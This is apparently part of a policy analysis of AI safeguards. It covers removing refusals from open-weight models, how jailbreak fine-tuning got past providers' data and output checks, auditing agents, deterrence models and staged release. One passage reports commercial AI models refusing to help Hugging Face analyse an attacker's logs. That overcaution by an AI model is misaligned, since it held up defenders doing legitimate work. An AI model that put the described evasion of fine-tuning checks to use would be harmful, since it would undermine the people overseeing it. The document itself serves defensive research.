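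### From stripped models to misuse

People have many uses for a model that doesn't refuse requests, so a download doesn't show criminal intent. 10a Labs classified 25% of the 1,643 applications as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The 25% is a rough figure because an AI model did the sorting and nobody checked its accuracy.

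Lin and colleagues looked for criminal services more directly. They found 52 web applications running on uncensored models, with services including malicious code and help with hacking, and 32 related listings on three underground forums. Experienced forum members were giving newcomers instructions and scripts for building cheap alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots. This is further evidence of sharing, because members pass on skills as well as finished models. Neither study measures how many victims these services have or how much the victims lose, so *h* remains unknown for language models.

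The evidence of harm is much clearer for image models. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models made to depict identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, or about 430 times each. Of the 2,000 variants they examined more closely, 96% targeted women, and many carried labels that suggested sexual use. Making a variant can take as little as 15 minutes on a consumer computer.

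The most serious cases involve child sexual abuse imagery. In *Harm without limits* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes this imagery, reports that it identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, its analysts found 202 fine-tuned models, some of which offenders had trained on images of known victims.

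Most of these image variants teach a model something new, such as a particular person's face, and don't need to remove a refusal, so they are better evidence about sharing than about the cost of breaking safeguards. Some evidence suggests that the developer's first move matters too. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that the early Stable Diffusion models, released in 2022, became the dominant tools for sexual deepfakes, and that such models were used less for sexual content when sexual images had been filtered out of their training data. This doesn't prove that filtering reduced total sexual use, because users may have stayed with the unfiltered versions.

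### How long a removal cost lasts

The distribution of budgets also shifts over time, because the same money buys more computing and better methods each year. If the cost of an attack falls by a factor of *g* every year, it is *C* ÷ *g*^*t* after *t* years. An attacker with budget *B* can afford it after

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) ÷ ln(*g*) years

Two trends give a starting range of 1.4 to 4.2 for *g*. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year. The first trend alone gives the lower value, and the two multiplied together give the higher one. To keep the removal cost above $10,000 for three years, a developer would need it to start at about $27,000 if *g* is 1.4 and about $741,000 if *g* is 4.2. Doubling the starting cost extends that period by about two years at the lower value and six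 months at the higher.

Estimates of the software trend vary widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts it at about 1.6 times a year with the model's size and training data held fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 times a year, based on the cost of running models on standard tests. The research group Epoch AI concludes that the computing needed to train a model to a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the cheapest model to reach each level of capability and combines the results using subjective weights. The following table multiplies each estimate by 1.4 to account for hardware.

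| Software estimate | Software gain per year | *g* | Time bought by doubling the removal cost | Removal cost needed today to stay above $10,000 for three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | None | 1.4 | 2.1 years | $27,000 |
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 2.2 | 10 months | $112,000 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | 4.2 | 6 months | $741,000 |
| Epoch AI, ten times a year | 10 | 14 | 3 months | $27 million |
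| MIRI | 60 | 84 | 8 weeks | $5.9 billion |

A range from $27,000 to $5.9 billion is too wide for a developer to plan with, but it narrows considerably once the developer identifies which costs these trends apply to.

### Testing the extrapolation

Most of the software trend doesn't apply to fine-tuning a model that is already public. The estimates track how cheaply someone can train or run any model at a given level of capability, often a newer and smaller one. A released model stays the same size, so the 300-million-token attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models will take as many operations in 2030 as it does now. Better fine-tuning methods could reduce the number of tokens or failed runs, but nobody has measured how fast that is happening.

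Software progress reduces the cost of training a substitute. If the cost falls by a factor of 4.2 each year, the $4.2 million in chip time for a model like gpt-oss-120b drops below $10,000 in about four years. An attacker with $10,000 could then train a comparable model, so even a safeguard that nobody could remove would no longer price them out. At a factor of 1.4 a year, the same drop would take 18 years.

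Renting chips has recently become more expensive. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% rise in H100 rental prices. According to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*, the hourly price of a one-year rental rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Over a longer period, some prices fell and others rose. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* compares median hourly prices in October 2024 and November 2026. The oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06, the group that includes the H100 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45. Newer chips do more work per hour, so the price of a single operation may still have fallen. But an attacker who rents the same kind of chip as two years ago may not pay any less.

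Data and labour costs do not follow either trend. In the earlier $47,020 estimate for restoring filtered knowledge, computing accounted for only $1,020. Applying a *g* of 4.2 to the whole sum would reduce it to $635 in three years. If only computing got cheaper at that rate, the attack would still cost $46,014 after three years.

Neither figure is a good forecast, because these costs tend to fall in jumps. If someone leaks the dataset, the cost falls by $30,000 in a day. The program that simplified removing refusals suddenly reduced the labour involved, and a capable coding agent could do the same for fine-tuning. For safeguards that depend on scarce data or skill, a developer would learn more by estimating the yearly chance of such a leak or tool than by assuming a smooth rate of decline.

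Safeguards protect for even less time when attackers share their modified models. In the population of 10,000, two people can pay a removal cost of $50,000, and there is a 10% chance that one of them publishes the result. If the cost falls by a factor of 4.2 each year, about eight people can pay after one year and 35 after two, and the chance of publication rises to 34% and then 83%. An attacker with $1,000 would have to wait 2.7 years to remove the safeguards alone, but will probably be able to download a published model within two. If the cost falls by a factor of 1.4 each year, the chance of publication after two years is only 18%.

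### What delay was worth to game publishers

Game publishers have long paid for copy protection they expect to fail. Denuvo makes PC games hard to copy until someone finds a way around it and shares the "crack". In a study in *Entertainment Computing*, William Volckmann estimated how much revenue Denuvo protects by delaying cracks. According to TechSpot, he found that a game's popularity, price and genre did not predict how quickly it was cracked. Because the timing seemed random, he could compare games cracked early with games cracked late and treat the difference in sales as the effect of the crack.

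Volckmann estimated that a crack in the first week reduced a game's revenue by about 20%, and one after six weeks by about 5%, as Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports. A crack after 12 weeks made almost no difference. For a game that would otherwise earn $10 million, delaying a crack from the first week to six weeks after release is therefore worth about $1.5 million. The percentages are approximate because Volckmann had to estimate sales from user reviews and player counts.

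The result shows that a safeguard can be worth buying even if everyone knows it will eventually fail. The value of a delay depends on when the losses would occur. heise online's *Games* explains that video games earn so little after the first 12 weeks that protection no longer matters. Harm from misuse of an AI model is not concentrated in the period after release. If attackers would do $10 million of harm a year for as long as they have the model, a six-month delay prevents $5 million of harm, but the yearly harm continues after that. A single late success with a biological weapon could also be as bad as an early one.

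A model's value to attackers can still fade, as a game's sales do, because newer models overtake it. Protection then only has to last until an equally capable unprotected model is available. Delay also helps more if defenders use the time. Software companies can fix many vulnerabilities in six months, but developing and stockpiling a vaccine may take years.

Protection can collapse quickly across many products at once, as Denuvo's did recently. In December 2025, Tom's Hardware reports, a group published a new way to bypass Denuvo, with documentation. Other people reused the method, and one major game lost its protection within an hour of its release. By the end of April 2026, a well-known distributor of pirated games said that people had cracked or bypassed Denuvo in all single-player games except those for virtual reality, according to Fontana (2026). A publisher who had counted on several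 weeks of protection, based on past games, would have got none. A developer who uses one type of safeguard on several models faces the same risk.

Publishers can also sue the people who break the protection, because so few have the skill. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports that Denuvo sued one person in September 2026 over cracks for 26 games. A leading piracy group closed down soon afterwards, though Tagliaferri (2026), in *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti*, notes that new cracks kept appearing. Lawsuits would achieve less against the more than 1,000 accounts that produce stripped language models, because anyone with the same free program could replace most of them. They might work better against people who restore filtered knowledge, because only a few are likely to have both the data and the skill.

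No one has yet done a study like Volckmann's for AI. People have stripped the safeguards from large open models within days of release, so there is little variation in delay to study. If future safeguards last for different lengths of time, researchers could compare how many malicious applications appear for each model before and after the first stripped copy. Attackers probably work hardest on the most useful models, so researchers would have to account for the timing being less random than it was for games.

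## Fine-tuning on the developer's own servers

In hosted fine-tuning the weights stay with the developer, so an attacker has to get past the developer at every stage. The developer can ask who the customer is, screen the training examples, test the tuned model before anyone uses it and monitor later requests. If it finds misuse, it can close the account, withdraw the model and fix the weakness the attacker used. A successful attacker has no copy of the weights to share, although they can still share the method.

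### Checks before and after training

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two automatic checks on customers' versions of OpenAI models. Before training, software scans the examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds anything above a set severity. After training, Microsoft tests the tuned model in a simulated conversation and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful. Customers can't change the thresholds. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a similar test of the finished model in 13 categories, each with its own pass mark. If a model fails, OpenAI tells the customer which categories it failed, which helps honest customers repair their datasets but also helps attackers adjust theirs to pass the test.

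Some defences work only if the developer controls both training and use. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one called BackdoorAlign. The provider adds a few safety examples to the customer's data, each starting with a secret string of 150 random tokens. Training links the string to safe behaviour, and the provider then silently adds it to the start of every request. Eleven such examples restored safety to nearly its original level. This would not work on a released model, because the attacker could leave out the string.

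### What got past the checks in 2025

In early 2025, researchers at FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro through the providers' own services (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso et al., 2025, *Illusory Safety*). The models refused almost every harmful request before fine-tuning and very few afterwards, and all then scored above 80% for harmfulness. The researchers said a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped these attacks.

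The full study, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), extended the result to newer models, including GPT-4.1. The attacks succeeded on all three fine-tuning services tested. OpenAI's service and Amazon's, which hosted the Claude model, screened training data, while Google's Vertex AI did not. A fine-tuning job cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. The attack did little damage to general knowledge in three of the four OpenAI models tested for it.

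These models are old now, but one of the weaknesses is more general. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that a provider can't rely on judging training examples or answers one at a time, because an attack can consist entirely of items that look harmless individually. A provider has to look at the dataset and the tuned model together.

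### An agent that audits the whole job

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an agent that audits fine-tuning jobs. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 the training data and access to the model before and after tuning, and asked it to score each job's risk from 0 to 10. The agent could form a theory about the data and then question the tuned model as an attacker would. They tested it on eight models tuned with published attacks, all of which had evaded the existing defences, and five harmless ones. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools.

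The table shows the percentage of audits of malicious models that raised an alarm, at three rates of false alarms.

| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard set of harmful questions | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| The training data | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| The data, both models and questions adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
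| All tools | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |
| Ten audits using the data and both models, reviewed by another agent | 49.4 | 50.7 | 55.8 |

The headline detection rate, 56.2% at a 1% false-alarm rate, depends heavily on one audit. The 1% is a single false alarm in 100 audits of harmless models, and setting the threshold high enough to avoid it cuts detection to 6.2%. Having another agent review ten audits gives steadier results, but five harmless models are too few to establish a false-alarm rate for a service with thousands of customers.

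Some false alarms also revealed real weaknesses. One model, tuned on Kashmiri text without malicious intent, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. Egler and colleagues conclude that attackers could still frequently evade their system, which did not include monitoring of the model in use. Such monitoring would give the provider another chance to catch attackers. Neither Microsoft's guide nor OpenAI's gives detection or false-alarm rates for the company's own checks.

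### One attacker in 10,000 jobs

Suppose one job in 10,000 is malicious and a check wrongly flags 1% of honest jobs. Even if the check catches every attack, it flags about 100 honest customers for each attacker. If it catches only 56.2% of attacks, it flags about 178 honest customers for each attacker it catches. If the provider automatically banned every flagged customer, more than 99% of the bans would fall on honest customers.

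A second review greatly reduces the number of honest customers who are wrongly flagged. If a human reviewer clears 95% of the honest jobs and keeps 90% of the malicious ones flagged, about five honest jobs and 0.51 malicious ones remain, or about ten honest customers for each attacker. The reviewer checks only about 100 jobs instead of 10,000. At $50 per review, each attacker caught costs about $10,000, not counting any harm to honest customers.

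Customers notice false alarms. On OpenAI's developer forum, one customer reported in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* that a dataset which had previously passed now failed with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another customer complained that the service had rejected clean data as unsafe without explaining why. These are anecdotes, and nobody outside the company can check the data, but they show why a provider might loosen a strict threshold even though it catches more attackers.

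The ratio of honest to malicious customers is also a poor measure of a check's value. If the check deters most attackers, malicious jobs become rarer and a larger share of its alarms are false. A provider that judged the check only by the attackers it catches might then abandon it, even though it was deterring most of them.

### The inspection rate that deters

A provider can run automatic checks on every job, but an agent's audit or a human review costs more, so it may use these on only some jobs. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models this kind of decision, using the example of a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without permission. The auditor commits to a probability of inspecting each target and to a penalty for anyone it catches. The employee sees this policy and chooses which violation to commit, if any.

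For hosted fine-tuning, let *G* be the value of a harmful model to the attacker, *f* the fee for a job and *x* the penalty. If the provider inspects a job with probability *p* and inspections never miss, the attacker expects to gain

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *x* − *f*

Staying away is worth zero. The attacker therefore gives up when this sum is zero or less, which happens at

*p* ≥ (*G* − *f*) ÷ (*G* + *x*)

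If inspections catch only a fraction *q* of attacks, the provider has to divide this rate by *q*. The table uses a gain of $10,000, the $50 fee from FAR.AI's tests and illustrative penalties.

| Penalty | Inspection rate needed if inspections never miss | Inspection rate needed if they catch 56.2% |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 99.3% | Impossible |
| $1,000 | 90.5% | Impossible |
| $10,000 | 49.8% | 88.5% |
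| $90,000 | 10.0% | 17.7% |

With the weaker detector, even inspecting every job deters this attacker only if the penalty is at least $7,700. A higher penalty makes every inspection more effective, but Blocki and colleagues also lower the auditor's payoff as the penalty rises, because harsh penalties create a fearful environment. For a model provider, much of that reduction comes from honest customers who lose their accounts after a false alarm, or who avoid the service because they fear this will happen.

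The provider should make it hard to predict which jobs it will inspect more deeply. Kim and colleagues argue that in audits of training data, attackers can exploit even small regularities in who gets checked. Unlike someone who downloads weights, a customer can't see the result of the provider's random draw beforehand. The provider should still expect attackers to shift where they attack in response to its inspection rates. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), which models many different attackers facing one auditor, compares audit probabilities to road tolls that redirect traffic.

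### When a banned attacker comes back

A private company can't fine or imprison anyone, so its main penalty is a ban, which costs the attacker only the price of a new account. If opening one requires an email address and a prepaid card, *x* might be $20.

Suppose the provider audits every job, catches 56.2% of attacks and bans the customer each time. An attacker who keeps returning needs an average of 2.3 jobs to get one through and loses 1.3 accounts. At $50 per job and $20 per replacement account, the expected cost is $140. If the provider doesn't charge for jobs that fail its checks, which is Microsoft's policy, the expected cost falls to $76. If replacing a banned account cost $10,000 instead of $20, the total would be about $12,900.

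This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is unlikely. Egler and colleagues' auditor found some kinds of attack much more easily than others, so an attacker with a well-hidden method might succeed at once, while one with an obvious method could fail repeatedly. The provider can also learn from failed jobs on its own servers, whereas it can't see failures on a downloaded model. But privacy commitments may limit what it learns. Microsoft's evaluation stores only the verdict and not the training data, which makes it harder to recognise the same dataset under a new name.

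Customer verification makes it more expensive for an attacker to return. A provider could ask for identity documents, company registration or a record of ordinary use before allowing fine-tuning. An attacker would then need a stolen identity or a front company for each new account. But honest customers have to be verified too. If verification costs $30 per customer and one customer in 10,000 is malicious, the provider and its customers together spend $300,000 per attacker. That could make sense for a model that can help with biological weapons, but it is hard to justify for one whose worst likely use is spam.

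A provider can therefore reserve strict verification for its most capable models. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) includes a similar extension, in which the auditor can choose a different punishment for each target instead of one for all.

OpenAI has gone further and is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026. On July 2, those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost the ability to start new fine-tuning jobs. The remaining customers can't start new jobs after January 6, 2027, but existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

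OpenAI gives no reason for the closure, so misuse may or may not have been the cause. After the closure, a banned customer can no longer return with a new account and would have to take over or buy access to an existing one. Attackers could also try Microsoft, whose *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists several OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1, though GPT-5 is available only in a private preview. It also lists open models such as gpt-oss-20b. Strict checks on those would do little against misuse, because an attacker can download the same weights and fine-tune them elsewhere.

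### A race to find weaknesses

Besides screening and banning individual customers, a provider can look for weaknesses in its own service and repair them. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) model this as a race in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. Their paper covers deployed AI systems in general, but the model fits hosted fine-tuning well.

The developer finds and closes weaknesses at a rate *m* before an attacker exploits them. If the attacker gets there first, the developer repairs the damage at a rate *μ*, so the attacker has access for 1/*μ* days on average. The attacker chooses an amount of search effort, *a*, at a cost of *c* per unit. Each unit adds *r* to the rate at which the attacker finds weaknesses, and access is worth *v* per day. The attacker's expected payoff is

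(*v* ÷ *μ*) × *ra* ÷ (*ra* + *m*) − *ca*

The fraction in the middle is the chance that the attacker wins the race. Starting from no effort, the first small amount raises this chance by *r*/*m* per unit, which is worth *vr*/(*mμ*). Later units add less. If the first isn't worth its cost, none is, so the attacker stays away when

*m* × *μ* ≥ *vr* ÷ *c*

Suppose access is worth $1,000 a day to the attacker, and spending $1,000 lets them find an average of 0.1 weaknesses a day. Then *vr*/*c* is 0.1. If the developer repairs a compromise in two days on average, *μ* is 0.5 and *m* has to be 0.2, which means the developer has to find a weakness within five days on average. If repair takes 30 days, the developer would have to find three weaknesses a day.

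In the product *m* × *μ*, fast repair can make up for slow discovery, but only if the attacker's gain builds up over time. A fraudster who needs a model every day loses most of its value if the provider withdraws it after two days. Someone who needs one good answer about a pathogen may get it within minutes, so faster repair does almost nothing to stop them, and the provider has to rely on finding the weakness before the attacker does or blocking the answer.

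### When deterrence is worth buying

Majumdar and Chavan then hold the repair rate fixed and ask how much the developer should invest in discovery. The answer depends on κ, the cost of raising *m* by one unit. If κ is high, the developer should add no discovery beyond what it already has. If κ is intermediate, it should add some and accept that attacks will continue. If κ is low, it should add exactly enough to deter the attacker.

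The next table continues the example, with repair taking two days on average. The developer already finds weaknesses at a rate of 0.05 a day and loses $10,000 for each day of misuse. All figures are illustrative.

| Price of raising the discovery rate by 0.1 a day | Best discovery rate per day | Chance of compromise | Extra spending | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | 0.05 | 50% | $0 | $10,000 |
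| $7,500 | 0.089 | 33% | $2,920 | $6,670 |
| $4,000 | 0.2 | 0% | $6,000 | $0 |

If existing defences don't already deter the attacker, full deterrence is worth buying when

κ ≤ *L* × *c* ÷ (2 × *v* × *r*)

where *L* is the developer's loss per day of misuse. Here *c*/*r* is what the attacker pays for one unit of discovery rate, and *L*/*v* compares the developer's loss with the attacker's gain. In the example the loss is ten times the gain, so deterrence is worthwhile as long as the developer pays no more than five times as much as the attacker for the same speed of discovery. The repair rate cancels out of the condition, because slower repair makes deterrence more expensive but also increases the loss it prevents.

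The best discovery rate changes continuously with price, so a small error in estimating κ causes only a small error in how much discovery the developer buys.

Developers can usually buy faster repair as well. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical experiments, where attacks were very cheap, the developer did best by putting all the extra money into repair. Compared with spending on discovery alone, this cut the expected time under compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 units and the developer's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. Fine-tuning attacks are cheap too, which suggests that providers should take repair seriously, although the experiment's numbers don't come from real attacks.

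How much a repair covers matters as much as its speed. Suppose a service has 100 weaknesses in ten equally large families, and each round of testing hits one weakness at random. By Majumdar and Chavan's formula, fixing them one at a time takes 519 rounds on average, but only 29 if each repair closes a whole family. A provider makes the broader kind of repair when it learns to recognise the method behind a malicious dataset instead of just blocking that dataset. Both figures assume that repairs last, which the provider has to keep checking as it updates its models.

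### Why released weights can't be repaired

A developer can't raise *μ* for copies of released weights, because it can't recall or fix them. If access never ends, *μ* is zero, so *m* × *μ* is also zero no matter how fast the developer finds weaknesses. The deterrence condition then can't hold for any attacker who values continued access.

In practice, a stolen or stripped model loses its value as better ones appear, which limits the attacker's gain much as a slow repair would. If that takes a year on average, *μ* is 1/365 per day, and the attacker in the example would stay away only if the developer found more than 36 weaknesses a day. When the developer could repair a compromise in two days, the threshold was one weakness every five days. The comparison understates the disadvantage of open release, because finding a weakness after release doesn't protect the copies people already have, and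 attackers have no reason to install a corrected version.

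## Choosing safeguards and release terms

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide how much to spend on safeguards and whether to share the weights at all. Both decisions require an estimate of what each option would cost and what harm it would prevent.

### The value of one more dollar of removal cost

Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. How difficult the developer makes it depends on what the defence costs, how much usefulness the model loses for honest users, and how much harm undeterred attackers do. The developer bears only a share of that harm.

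Suppose that raising the removal cost *C* by $1 costs the developer *k* in defence spending and costs honest users *u* in lost usefulness. If the developer counts a share χ of the harm, and bears *u* in full through lost customers, the extra dollar is worth buying when

χ × *N* × *h* × *f*(*C*) > *k* + *u*

As before, *N* is the number of attackers, *h* is the harm each does, and *f*(*C*) is the share of them who would give up if the attack cost one dollar more. The left side drops to about zero once *C* exceeds the price of an equally good substitute. It can be much larger where the extra dollar would stop someone from publishing a copy with the safeguards removed.

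The best removal cost was about $3,200 for the earlier population of 10,000 attackers, whose number halves whenever the removal cost doubles. That assumed *k* was $96 and honest users lost no usefulness. If they also lost $288 for every dollar added to the removal cost, the right side of the equation would be four times as large and the best removal cost would halve to about $1,600.

### Harm that falls on other people

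Most victims of misuse are not the developer's customers and have no practical way to make the developer compensate them. The next table shows what the same developer would choose if it counted only part of the harm, again assuming no lost usefulness. The last column adds the developer's spending to all the remaining harm, no matter who bears it.

| Share of harm the developer counts | Removal cost it chooses | Spending on defence | Attackers who remain | Total cost to everyone |
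|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3,230 | $309,000 | 31 | $619,000 |
| 10% | $1,020 | $97,000 | 98 | $1.08 million |
| 1% | $320 | $30,000 | 310 | $3.13 million |

A developer that counts only a tenth of the harm spends about a third of what it should. Because attackers' budgets are spread smoothly, the shortfall grows gradually as the developer counts less of the harm. With a single attacker, spending would switch suddenly instead.

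The same problem can push a developer toward either open or hosted release. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, defines a private developer's payoff as its profit minus the share of discounted harm that it bears. Hosting brings in subscriptions and usage data, so a developer may keep a model closed even when the public would gain from release. It may also publish weights to win users, set a technical standard and undercut a competitor's product, even when the harm to others exceeds the benefit.

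Developers can also put too much into safeguards when the drawbacks fall on honest users. Commey describes an incident in July 2026, when the model-sharing site Hugging Face was investigating an intrusion into its systems. It tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the job with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. The companies whose models refused probably lost little, but the refusals delayed a defender in the middle of an attack.

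### Release as a safeguard

Between publishing everything and hosting everything, a developer can give vetted researchers access first, approve each download, or release in stages. It could also publish most of the weights and freeze or encrypt a small safety-critical part, as in *Gradient Immunity*. The paper excludes attackers who bypass or replace the protected part, so its results are of little use for estimating the resources they would need.

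*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) ties these options to three levels of risk. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. A model in the green zone can be released with open weights, provided the risk is acceptable even after someone has removed its safeguards or maliciously fine-tuned it. The developer should stage or restrict the release of a model in the yellow zone, and suspend the release of one in the red zone. To place a model in a zone, the developer has to find out what an attacker could make it do.

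### OpenAI plays the attacker

OpenAI's simulated attack on gpt-oss-120b before its release, described earlier, is still the most detailed public example. In the model card, OpenAI asks whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to the company's "High" level of danger in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. The answers matter separately to the release decision, because a model can be dangerous in absolute terms and still add little to what attackers already have.

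Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with the closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it.

In biology, fine-tuning raised the model's scores substantially, partly because it stopped refusing to answer. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built extra training data for that skill.

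Fine-tuning improved the model's hacking much less. The researchers trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, but its improvement on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. On simulated networks, no model completed any task without hints. Wallace and colleagues point out that the original model had never refused the hacking tests, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove, and that most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

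They also estimated that solving 75% of the professional puzzles would take about 367 attempts at each. Someone searching public code for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss, so they underestimated what attackers could do with other open models and probably overestimated what gpt-oss would add. That comparison errs on the side of caution, but other limits of the study would make gpt-oss look less risky than it is. The researchers used small training sets and basic tools, and they did not try to restore the biology content that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets before training, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. This suggests the filter was too light to matter much.

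The test also fixed the attacker's budget and measured how capable the stripped model could become. It did not look for the smallest budget that works, so it doesn't show what a less wealthy attacker would have to pay.

Wallace and colleagues warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models. Suppose a developer will release any model that scores no more than 3 points above the best open model. Ten such releases in a row could raise the best open score by 30 points without breaking the rule.

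### What developers have done since

In a framework published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues call testing under malicious fine-tuning necessary before open release. They also recommend stricter capability limits for open models than for hosted ones.

Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3. It announced the model on August 14, 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on Chrome's code engine, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Z.ai released the weights on August 28. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the company used the two weeks for additional safety evaluation. The licence requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the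 model as a service to others, so the requirement applies to few malicious fine-tuners.

The extra evaluation did not produce strong safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic sells competing closed models, so it has an interest in this result, but others have also documented GLM-5.3's practical abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how the model turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each.

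### Who a restriction delays

A developer that keeps a model closed delays only the people who can't get something similar elsewhere. Commey builds a model around this point, with four release policies:

- controlled access through the developer's servers
- early access for selected defenders, followed by public release
- open weights with safeguards
- open weights with minimal restrictions

Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders each look for a substitute, such as a foreign model or stolen weights. If a group finds one at a rate of λ per year, it waits 1/λ years on average. With future years discounted at a rate ρ, the group's expected time with the capability is

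*A* = λ ÷ (ρ × (λ + ρ))

In Commey's illustrative example, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70, with a discount rate ρ of 0.35. Adversaries then wait about 1.05 years for a substitute and defenders 1.43, so adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of use and defenders get 1.90. Under restriction, adversaries get more discounted years of use than defenders whenever they find substitutes faster.

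With immediate release, everyone gets the model at once. If the model were restricted instead, 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would still have no substitute after one year, so immediate release gives access to a larger share of defenders than of adversaries.

Commey stresses that this alone does not justify release. Opportunistic attackers, who lack the means to find a substitute, gain nearly the full benefit of a public model. The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence, and nobody can recall it once it is released. Depending on these factors, controlled access can be better no matter how quickly adversaries find substitutes.

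With Commey's baseline values, early access for defenders did best, narrowly ahead of open weights with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards came first in 43.6%, early access in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages are not the probabilities that each option is best. When Commey widened the ranges of the assumptions, controlled access came first in 32.3% of combinations, almost as often as open weights with safeguards (33.4%).

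In Commey's game-theoretic model, safeguards are free for sophisticated adversaries to remove but deter many opportunistic ones. Ordinary refusal training can therefore be worth having even though experts can remove it. But the analysis leaves out attackers who would pay $1,000 to remove a safeguard but not $50,000. These are the attackers a tamper-resistant AI model would stop, so Commey's results can't show what such a model is worth.

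### Giving defenders the model first

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) look more closely at early access in *The Oracle's Gambit*. The developer moves first and chooses how many weeks defenders will have a new model before attackers get it. Attackers and defenders then race over the same software flaws, and each side can try one step a week. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender has to find it and then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install.

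A step that succeeds with probability κ each week takes 1/κ weeks on average. The table applies this to one flaw, using the paper's estimates for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the stronger Mythos Preview. It leaves out the attacker's other option of working backwards from a shipped patch.

| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
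| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds up both but widens the attacker's lead, because the attacker has fewer steps. Giving it only to the defender puts the defender ahead.

In the full game with two flaws, the best head start is 24 weeks, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. With one flaw, the best head start is 12 weeks. Some period of early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations, depending on which model replaced which.

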